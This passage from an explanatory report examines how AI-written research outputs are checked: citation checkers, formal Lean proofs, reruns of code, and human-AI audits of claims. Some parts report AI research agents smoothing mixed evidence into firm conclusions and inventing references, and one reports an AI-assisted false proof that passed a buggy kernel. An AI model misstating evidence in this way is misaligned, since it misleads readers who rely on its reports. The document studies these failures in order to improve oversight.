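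The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which is enough to reveal frequent errors but too few to measure a low error rate precisely. If 5 of 50 verdicts were wrong, the true error rate could lie between about 3 and 22 per cent. The judge also had to give a score of 0 whenever it was uncertain, so "unsupported" includes claims it was unsure about. The paper describes cutting source text to 5,000 characters only for the relevance judge and mentions no limit for the support judge, so the paper gives no sign that shortened sources affected the support verdicts.

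The way the program paired sentences with sources may matter more. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the writer meant that. It also judged each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together could fail against both. Longer searches probably produce more sentences like that. The method could therefore explain some of the decline with more tool calls, although it's hard to see how it would account for a fall as large as GPT-5.4's.

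A different judge might have given very different levels. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. Tests on 208 claims with human labels help explain why. The most lenient checker caught 54 per cent of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the good ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, caught 92 per cent but wrongly flagged 54 per cent. The strictest caught 97 per cent and wrongly flagged 75 per cent. A high unsupported rate can therefore consist largely of false alarms.

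The checkers often flagged different citations. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60 to 80 per cent. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, found similar disagreement over 2,000 claims. One checker flagged 28.8 per cent of them as unsupported and another flagged 11.0 per cent, but only 8.7 per cent of the claims were flagged by both.

A failed support check doesn't always mean that the model made the claim up. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with exact quotes. The attached quotes fully supported only 37.1 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the figure rose to 85.1 per cent when a second model searched the other sections that Opus had read. Most of the missing evidence was therefore in text that Opus had read but not quoted. This is a much milder fault than invention for a reader who wants to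 know whether the claim is right, but the citation still doesn't help a reader who wants to check it herself.

### Setting the detection rate in advance

Since checkers differ so much in strictness, Goo and colleagues propose choosing a detection rate first and deriving the strictness from it. The user collects *n* citations that people have judged bad, has the checker score each for support, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The checker then flags any new citation that scores no higher than the *k*th score in that list, where

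*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the share of misses that the user will accept. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 bad citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new bad citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the checker flags it with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The proof needs no assumption about how good the checker is. A poor checker simply flags many more good citations to reach the same rate.

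The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of one kind of bad citation, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper and was easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37 per cent of harder cases, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Resetting it with examples like the new ones restores the guarantee but also flags more citations. Any planted-error test calls for the same caution, because a checker that catches crude planted errors may miss subtle real ones.

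### Clear errors and partial support

Checkers from late 2026 can be very good when the question is narrow. *AtomCite* (2026) tests each claim against the specific page it cites. On real citations, it caught between 97.3 and 98.6 per cent of the errors, as judged by two people who had not seen its verdicts. Every error it missed was a claim that the page supported in part.

Partial support is hard to judge because it is a matter of degree. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades citations on a scale that includes sources that are unrelated to the claim, contradict it or fully support it. It treats an overgeneralised or overstated claim as a minor error. If Marlow and Dietz studied one city, "lower limits can cut deaths by 40 per cent" is perhaps acceptable, while "lower limits cut deaths by 40 per cent" overstates the finding, though two careful people could disagree about either sentence.

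Scores drop when the checker has to name the exact kind of fault. *GANDR* (2026) compared a checker for legal answers with two law-trained annotators who used the same four labels, and the exact label matched in 45.8 per cent of cases. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different labels for it. For the clerk, that matters much less than failing to flag an unsupported claim. *Peerify* (2026) tested checkers on claims from peer reviews, and none got more than 38 per cent of 300 hand-labelled claims right, even with the full text available. *RefVerifier* (2026) did better with a tool that reads whole cited papers, reaching 71 per cent agreement on real manuscripts in a median of 11 minutes. All three papers date from September 2026, so age does not explain the low scores.

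Users may not notice whether a helpful tool is also accurate. In *RefLens*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a checker that gives a language model the full text of a source and displays the passages the model picks out. The 35 people who tried it rated their trust at 4.15 out of 5, but those ratings don't measure whether the verdicts were right. The researchers warn against using the tool as a fully automated check.

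Better search and better judgment fix different errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) traced the errors of one checker on claims from three datasets. When the document store always contained the evidence needed, 56 of the 62 errors were wrong verdicts that the model gave even though it had all of that evidence. When the checker used a fuller collection, it made 90 errors. Of these, 68 arose because some of the evidence was missing or never reached the model, and only 20 were wrong verdicts on complete evidence. AtomCite's high scores come from the first kind of task, since the cited page is already known, whereas a checker that has to search for evidence can make both kinds of error.

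Weakness on partial support matters because overstatement is common in AI-written reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied "smoothing", where a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contradictions. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one of the four question sets, 27 per cent of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. The figure was about 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

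A simple support check would pass many of these conclusions, because at least one cited source backs part of each. The scores come from a model's judgment, and a model instructed to look for objections may find some that a fair reader would ignore. The absolute levels are therefore less reliable than the differences between systems. On that question set, the rate of severe cases (a score of 4 or 5) was 2 to 4 per cent for Sol and Opus and 35 per cent for Gemini.

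### When the source itself is wrong

A perfect support check would still pass a false claim if its source was out of date, and Huang and colleagues' re-audit found an example. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A large 2011 study supports the claim, so a support check would pass it. Later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, and DeepFact-Eval, which had searched more widely, rejected the claim. That verdict is arguable because the later studies counted a broader range of conditions.

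DeepResearchEval, by Wang and colleagues, uses a program to divide a report into parts and pick out statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then searches the web and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The paper tested nine commercial systems from 2025, with 100 reports from each. The share of statements labelled right ranged from 59 per cent for Perplexity to 82 per cent for Manus. Statements labelled wrong were fairly rare. An average report from OpenAI's system had about 46 checkable statements, of which the agent labelled 35 right, 3 wrong and 8 unknown.

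The unknown statements make it hard to rely on a pass. Some may be invented, while others may be true but supported only by a source that is behind a paywall or that the search missed. Passing them lets invented claims through, and flagging them produces false alarms on obscure but correct claims, which are often why people commission research.

To test the checker, four experts labelled 80 statements and agreed with it on 73 per cent. A reviewer then re-examined 20 of the disputed statements and judged the checker right on 70 per cent of them, mainly because it had searched more thoroughly. This suggests that the 73 per cent figure understates its accuracy. But the reviewer had help from GPT-5.2, which could have been biased towards the verdicts of another OpenAI model, and nobody rechecked the statements on which the experts and the checker agreed.

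*CompareDR*, from November 2026, covers newer systems, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Its evaluator checks only the claims that could change its assessment of a report. It compares them with the cited sources and searches further if necessary. In one report on removing alcohol from wine, it found that Gemini had described one industrial process but cited a study of another, with different operating conditions. Another task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report cited a study by its year alone. The evaluator looked up the publication date and found that the study had appeared in September 2024.

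Such cases show that the source checks can find real faults, but the checks didn't visibly affect the main result. The evaluator agreed with a human reviewer's preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, both with the checks' findings and without them. Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 59 per cent. The human preferences may be a poor standard here, since someone comparing two long reports can prefer the one with a hidden citation error. The checks also made mistakes. An audit found mismatched publication years and cases where the evaluator had marked a report down because it couldn't open a source.

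### What the report leaves out

Every sentence in the council's report could pass both a support check and a truth check, and the report could still mislead by leaving out the six studies that found a reduction of about 10 per cent. Checking single claims more accurately doesn't solve this problem. The sentence "Marlow and Dietz found a 40 per cent reduction" is true, so even a thorough truth check that turned up the six studies might still pass it.

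Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes that summarise a consultation. They removed a fact from some accurate notes and added or altered one in others, then asked model judges to score each flawed note and its original. When a fact had been added or altered, the eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs. When a fact had been removed, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Rewording the question, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to make the judges usable on single notes. Fox and colleagues attribute the poor results on omissions to there being no text for the model to point at.

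It helped to have the program first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but it still missed most omissions. One version caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the intact ones. Another caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

A medical note is also an easy case, because the transcript contains everything the note should have recorded. A research report has no equivalent source, so *CompareDR* uses a list of requirements for each task, mostly about what a report must cover. People review the list before scoring begins. It catches a missing topic if somebody thought to list it. Singha Roy and colleagues' method searches for contrary evidence, which catches another kind of omission, where a report cites a document but omits its contrary findings. Neither method would find the six speed-limit studies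 if they appeared on no list and in no footnote. A fresh search of the literature might find them, but it could also miss important studies.

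## Which research results can a machine already settle?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a computer language precise enough for a program to check every step. If a step is missing, the check fails, so omissions, which are hard to catch in a research report, are the easiest fault to find in a formal proof. This makes formal proofs the strongest case for letting a machine replace human checking.

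### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with a program that checks them. To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and note that they add up to 2(*k* + *m*). In Lean, the mathematician first writes the statement, then a proof that supplies the number *k* + *m* and shows that 2*k* + 2*m* equals 2(*k* + *m*), usually by citing a library theorem that Lean has already checked. The mathematician can use shorthand and let Lean's search tools fill in routine steps. Lean expands the result into a complete record, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the mathematician wrote *k* × *m* by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

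A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whether an AI system found it by luck or after a thousand failed attempts. Fluent but wrong text can mislead a language model that judges citations, but it has no effect on the kernel. A pass is therefore very strong evidence that the proof is correct. A rejected proof may still be sound apart from one trivial step that the author left out, so a rejection is weak evidence of a real error.

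Until recently, few people could do this kind of check because it took so much work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls writing formal proofs "excruciatingly tedious". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this is because human proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, while a formal proof must include every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics that people have already formalised. AI systems now do much of this writing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) predict that peer review will therefore shift from checking lines to evaluating ideas.

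The tick that Lean shows beside a finished theorem is not enough, though, and Lean's official manual describes a series of stricter checks. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry", and the tick still appears if the skipped step is in an earlier result that the theorem relies on. Listing the theorem's axioms, the assumptions it takes without proof, reveals such gaps, since a complete proof needs only three standard ones. Replaying the stored proof through the kernel catches theorems that code added without a check.

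The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual recommends this only for high-risk cases, but it also puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as malicious code, so Comparator seems the sensible default for AI research outputs.

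The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's current version no longer had. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix for Lean's kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

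Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude models wrote one of the four under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. A false theorem could still get past every kernel, but that is much less likely than a human referee missing a bad step in a long proof.

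### Two results from November 2026

The Fourier transform converts a series of measurements, such as sound samples, into the frequencies they contain. Since 1965 the standard method has needed on the order of *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples, and nobody knew whether that was the minimum. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that it is not. As Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the proof concerns linear circuits, a model of computation in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. If *C*(*N*) is the smallest number of operations that will do, then for any small ε above zero and large enough *N*,

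*aN*(log *N*)^(1/2) ≤ *C*(*N*) ≤ *bN*(log *N*)^(1/2 + ε)

where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* may depend on ε.

The Lean proof covers both bounds, and its statements match the paper's, but it leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof, which took about four hours on an Apple computer, and found no gaps or extra axioms. Ikesan also planted an error by changing the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker rejected the altered statement. The rebuild used only Lean's standard kernel, so it could have missed a bug in that kernel.

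The machine-checked proof is better evidence that the theorem is true than a referee's report, but it doesn't show whether a phone maker should change anything. With a million samples, the new method would replace a factor of roughly 20 with one of roughly 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four to five, before counting constants that could wipe it out. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. If an AI research output cited the theorem as evidence that phones will soon process audio four times faster, the claim would be unsupported even though its source was a machine-checked proof.

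Anthropic's lattice results show the same gap with more at stake. Lattice-based encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because it should resist quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with Lean proofs. One gives a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

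The theorem doesn't establish whether encrypted messages are still safe. A panel of cryptographers examined that question in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to lattices built from *k* blocks of size *n*. For fixed *k*, its running time is *n*^O(log *n*), which grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the O hides a constant that multiplies the logarithm, and the theorem would be true whether that constant were 1 or 16. At *n* = 256, the logarithm (to base 2) is 8. With a constant of 1, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. With a constant of 16, it would take 256^128 = 2^1024 steps, which no computer could ever finish.

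CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest settings of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. Those standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain security by increasing *k*, whereas the theorem's speed-up applies as *n* grows. The panel used AI models to help estimate how many operations the attack needs, but that estimate is not part of the Lean proof.

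The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It still recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. That recommendation depends on forecasts and a comparison of risks, neither of which a proof assistant can check. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to news coverage that instead described the result as cracking advanced encryption.

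### Does the formal statement mean what its author meant?

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a version that all six kernel checks accepted as proved. In effect, it requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of the two primes gives zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so a sum smaller than the target also passes. For example, 6 − 20 = 0, so the primes 3 and 3 pass for 20, as they do for every other even number above 6. The kernels were correct to accept the proof, because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis made the error on purpose, but an author who forgot how Lean subtracts could write the same line by accident.

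Other slips come to light when nobody can prove the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a Lean version that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and can't be proved. The dangerous slips make a statement easier to prove than the author intended. Trying the false Goldbach statement on a few numbers would have exposed the error at once, and a program can do that too.

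Such tests are harder to devise when the statement depends on a long chain of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the list incomplete, and the theorem would then be false and unprovable.

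The Lean code may also prove less than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the large collection that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked these main results, so the mistake would be the reader's if she inferred that from "comes with Lean code". The code is still worth having. Three papers have since been retracted from the collection because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. According to the collection's own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some results without a formal proof "could have issues".

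Comparing a formal statement with a sentence in a paper is a support check, and whoever does it will sometimes get it wrong. Martin reports that only AI models have made this comparison for the lattice papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a public collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful. Formalization does leave people much less to read. The statement of the Fourier result, for example, is short, and the reader can skip the proof.

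A reader can rely on a Lean proof alone only if she wants the theorem and not the written argument for it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the two proofs do not correspond. If they are right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but it would not reveal an error in the written argument. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it draws on. The Lean proof's final statement matches Fermat's theorem. Some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers or use different definitions, though Asher found no mathematical error in either version. Anyone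 reusing one of those results would have to check what the Lean version covers.

### Rerunning a calculation

Most research results are not theorems, but many are the output of a program. Suppose that Marlow and Dietz, two fictional researchers, publish the data and code for their speed-limit study. Their city recorded 50 pedestrian deaths in the three years before the change and 30 in the three years after it. A checker installs the right software, runs the code and compares the output with the 40 per cent fall reported in the paper. This catches mistyped figures and results that an AI system made up.

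A match shows that the number follows from the data and the program. But if a line of code leaves out some of the deaths, the rerun will leave them out too. A program that only prints "40" would also pass. The Lean kernel is stricter than a rerun because it tests every step, not only the final output. A second program, written from the paper's description of its methods, would expose many such faults. But if the two programs disagreed, the reason might only be that the description was vague.

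Even flawless code may calculate the wrong quantity. Suppose that deaths in similar cities that kept the old limit fell from 200 to 130 over the same years, a drop of 35 per cent. The same drop would have left Marlow and Dietz's city with about 32.5 deaths without the new limit, and the actual figure of 30 is only 8 per cent lower. A machine can reproduce both the 40 per cent and the 8 per cent, but somebody has to choose between them by judging whether the other cities are a fair comparison.

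A failed rerun is hard to interpret because the data may be private or a software package may no longer be available. If the program uses random numbers, its output will vary a little from run to run, so the checker needs to know in advance how much variation is acceptable. The share of papers that an AI agent can reproduce is therefore not a reliable measure of how many are correct.

Reruns can also require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's theorem, his own computer couldn't handle the 13 million lines of code, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rerunning the code still takes much less effort than reading it.

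### Which claims in an ordinary report are like this?

Lean proofs and reruns both work because somebody has defined exactly what counts as a pass, and the test is decisive and takes far less work than a human check. An ordinary research report contains many claims of this kind, most of them small. In the council's report, a program can settle whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, whether a DOI belongs to the paper named beside it, whether a fall from 50 to 30 is a fall of 40 per cent, and whether the rows of a table add up to the total. If the report includes its own statistical analysis, a program can rerun that too.

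The claims that matter most to the council don't come with a fixed specification. For "Lower limits save lives", somebody has to decide which places and years count and what to compare them with, and "The evidence is strong" needs a standard for strength. Such a claim can often be replaced with one that a program can test, but the replacement may lose part of the meaning, as the false Goldbach did. For example, the report might claim that nobody else has studied a city of this size. A program can establish that a particular search of OpenAlex returns no other paper, but a study could still exist that the index doesn't cover or that describes the city in other words.

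## How good is the human check, alone and with a machine's help?

The claims that matter most to the council require judgment, so an automated checker can replace a person on those claims only if it judges them at least as well. That standard is lower than it may seem, because research that people have written, reviewed and edited still contains many citation errors, and specialists miss many planted errors in their own fields.

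### What gets past authors, reviewers and editors

Medical researchers have counted citation errors since the 1980s. They call it a "quotation error" when a source doesn't support the claim that cites it, even if nothing was quoted word for word. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations and estimated that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way. About 8 per cent contained a major error, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one paper supported a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome with sources that never mentioned the condition. An example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. At these rates, a paper with 50 cited claims would contain about eight errors, four of them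 major.

Older estimates were higher. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total at 25.4 per cent. Their figure was higher because many of the original studies divided errors by the number of references, although a paper often cites the same reference several times. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, divided by the number of citations instead and also got a lower rate. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the studies from their 2015 review this way, the rate fell to 17.0 per cent, almost the same as the new estimate. They found no improvement in papers published between 1984 and 2022.

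The rate varies widely between studies, and by their estimate a new study could find one anywhere between 5 and 46 per cent. Many of the studies also count citing a review instead of the original paper as an error, which a reader may not mind. Still, the average rate is roughly what a support check has to beat if the standard is published human work. Huang and colleagues' figures for their best checker imply that about 7 per cent of the claims it passed in an AI-written report would be bad. That is close to the rate of major errors in medical journals, although the definitions differ and the checker's figure comes from a test that favours it.

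Peer reviewers also let through references to works that don't exist. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases in 53 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers. Some were obvious without a database search. One reference gave its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) identifies two with placeholder text such as "Firstname Lastname".

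GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but its staff checked every flag by hand, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). The count is probably too low. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own checker on the proceedings, ignoring ordinary slips such as a wrong year or venue, and found at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers. Their checker cost about four cents a paper in one scan of a whole conference.

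The NeurIPS board replied, fairly, that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This probably explains some of the cases where the title is real and the listed authors are wrong. The board also said it had told reviewers to flag hallucinations that year, but many evidently didn't read the reference list, or read it without looking anything up.

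The NeurIPS audits cover only accepted papers, so they can't show how many invented references the reviewers caught. Zhao and colleagues came closer to a detection rate by tracing 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from bioRxiv, the biology archive, to the versions that journals later published. About 85 per cent of the invented references were still there, so authors, reviewers and editors together had removed only about 15 per cent, not counting any preprints that journals rejected. Moderators at arXiv do little better, letting through an estimated 79 per cent, although nobody asks them to audit reference lists.

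Without software, then, usually nobody checks whether references exist. A person who looked up every reference would do far better than these figures suggest, but journals and conferences can't assume that anyone has done so.

### Specialists checking alone

Huang and colleagues tested people who were trying to find errors. While building DeepFact-Bench, a set of claims from deep research reports, they recruited PhD students who had each published a peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the field they would check. Each student wrote six research questions for deep research systems to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims from each.

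The researchers had planted roughly a quarter of the items. Most of these were real sentences with a detail changed. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 60.8 per cent of the planted items correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

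This figure is easy to misread because 120 of the 143 planted items were false, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 84 per cent. The students got 87 items right and 56 wrong. They accepted at least 33 false claims, if they also rejected all 23 true ones, and at most 56, if they made no mistakes on the true ones. They therefore detected between 53 and 73 per cent of the false claims. The result mainly shows that specialists accept many planted errors, and it is very weak evidence of how often they reject true claims.

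Specialists may get fewer than four claims in ten wrong in an ordinary report, where most claims are right. Suppose that they catch 53 per cent of bad claims and never reject a good one. If 27 per cent of claims were bad, as among the unaltered claims in this test, they would judge about 87 per cent correctly. But about 15 per cent of the claims they passed would still be bad, which is a poor result for a check that takes so long.

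More time might have helped. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, about two-thirds of them in this first round. That is probably less than half an hour per claim, while Huang and colleagues say a hard claim can take hours. In a pilot, they also saw people's attention fade after the first several claims. People were slower and less accurate even slightly outside their specialism. The sample is also small, since 15 reports at three per student implies only five students.

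The students could recognise the errors once somebody pointed them out, though. When the researchers later revealed the planted items and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3 per cent of the labels. The council clerk, who isn't a traffic researcher and may have one afternoon to check several hundred claims, would probably catch fewer errors than the students did.

### Experts auditing an agent

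In the next stage, the same students saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, they could keep the label or change it. They didn't know how good the agent was, and the researchers had told them that both sides made mistakes. Three rounds followed, each with a stronger agent. Accuracy on the planted items rose to 80.4 per cent with a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, to 85.3 per cent with DeepFact-Eval on the same model, and to 90.9 per cent with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5.

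The lopsided mix of planted items doesn't explain away this gain. With the agent's help, the students judged 130 of 143 items correctly (90.9 per cent), so they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims, or 89 per cent. Working alone, they caught at most 73 per cent. No comparison group re-examined its verdicts without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. The 23 true items are too few to show whether the students also became too suspicious of true claims.

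Huang and colleagues break the results down by who was right at each stage. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, which match the first audit round.

| Expert alone | Agent alone | Expert after the audit | Share | Items, of 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
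| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The agent alone was right on about 73 per cent of the items, well above the experts' 61 per cent. Experts who audited the agent reached about 80 per cent. If the choice is between the agent and an unaided expert, the agent wins. But the expert still added about eight percentage points to what the agent achieved alone, so dropping her would have cost something. (Rejecting everything would have beaten all three.)

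The agent misled an expert in 2.8 per cent of all cases, but this could happen only when the expert had started out right and the agent was wrong. In those 23 cases, the expert deferred to the agent 4 times (17 per cent). When the agent was right and the expert wrong, the expert accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases (80 per cent). These experts were fairly good at telling a sound correction from a bad one.

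They corrected none of the 16 items that the expert and the agent had both got wrong. An audit of disagreements can hardly catch such errors, because matching verdicts give nobody a reason to look again. Those 16 items made up more than half of the 28 errors left after the round. If the expert and the agent had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared about 15, so the overlap was roughly what chance would produce. A pair with more similar blind spots would have gained less from working together.

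An AI agent can also act as the auditor. Huang and colleagues had each of three agents judge the claims alone and then decide between its own verdict and another agent's. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited agent had been alone. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. The researchers conclude that the evidence the two agents had found limited the result more than their skill at weighing it did. That weakens the case for reserving the final decision for a person, at least for claims like these. But the test used the same planted items, most of them false, so it is also a poor measure of false alarms.

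A person may not have to settle every disagreement. The researchers replayed the human audits as if the students had checked only some of the disagreements. After three rounds, auditing a quarter of them would have given 76.2 per cent accuracy, half 85.3 per cent and three-quarters 89.5 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for all of them. Someone short of time could therefore skip a quarter of the disagreements without losing much accuracy, but not most of them.

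### Reviewing papers with a machine's report

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine help also improves peer review. Their system lists a paper's claims, compares them with the literature, works through the derivations and, where it can, runs the authors' code. It then gives each claim a status, with the evidence for it, and leaves the decision on the paper to the reviewer. The human study used 36 papers and ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience.

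The participants began without help, listing each paper's checkable claims and judging them. The researchers pooled these lists with FactReview's and removed duplicates and invalid entries. On average, a participant had found 68.3 per cent of the claims in the pool, while FactReview alone had found 88.1 per cent. These figures measure only whether people and the machine noticed a claim, not whether they judged it correctly, and a person may leave out claims that she thinks don't matter. It is more worrying for the human check that participants marked 53.6 per cent of the claims they listed as "unverified", because they had noticed these claims but couldn't settle them.

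Other participants then reviewed each paper under one of three conditions. Codex, the alternative to FactReview, is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent.

| Help given | Real issues found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Report from Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| Report from FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

With FactReview's report, people found about two-thirds more issues in about a quarter of the time. The effect is large enough that it probably reflects a real benefit, but the comparison favors the system in three ways. The measured time excludes the time the system took to write its report, which could be up to an hour. The reference list of issues started from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, although annotators corrected that list and added to it. And the score counts only real issues, so a reviewer who also copied false criticisms from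 the report would not score lower.

The papers came from a set with about 120 listed claims each, so 24.8 minutes allows about 12 seconds per claim, which is too little time to check one. The reviewers must have used the report to decide where to look, which saves time but risks missing problems that the report leaves out. In a separate blind comparison, FactReview's reports covered 77.2 per cent of the confirmed issues that unaided reviewers had found and missed the rest. The study doesn't show whether a reviewer who starts from the report would still notice the missed issues.

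### Does a good checker make people stop looking?

This worry predates language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process leaves its operator with whatever the designers couldn't automate, plus the job of watching the machine. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose the skills needed to take over because they no longer practise them. Bainbridge added that if the machine has the job because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way to tell when it has decided badly.

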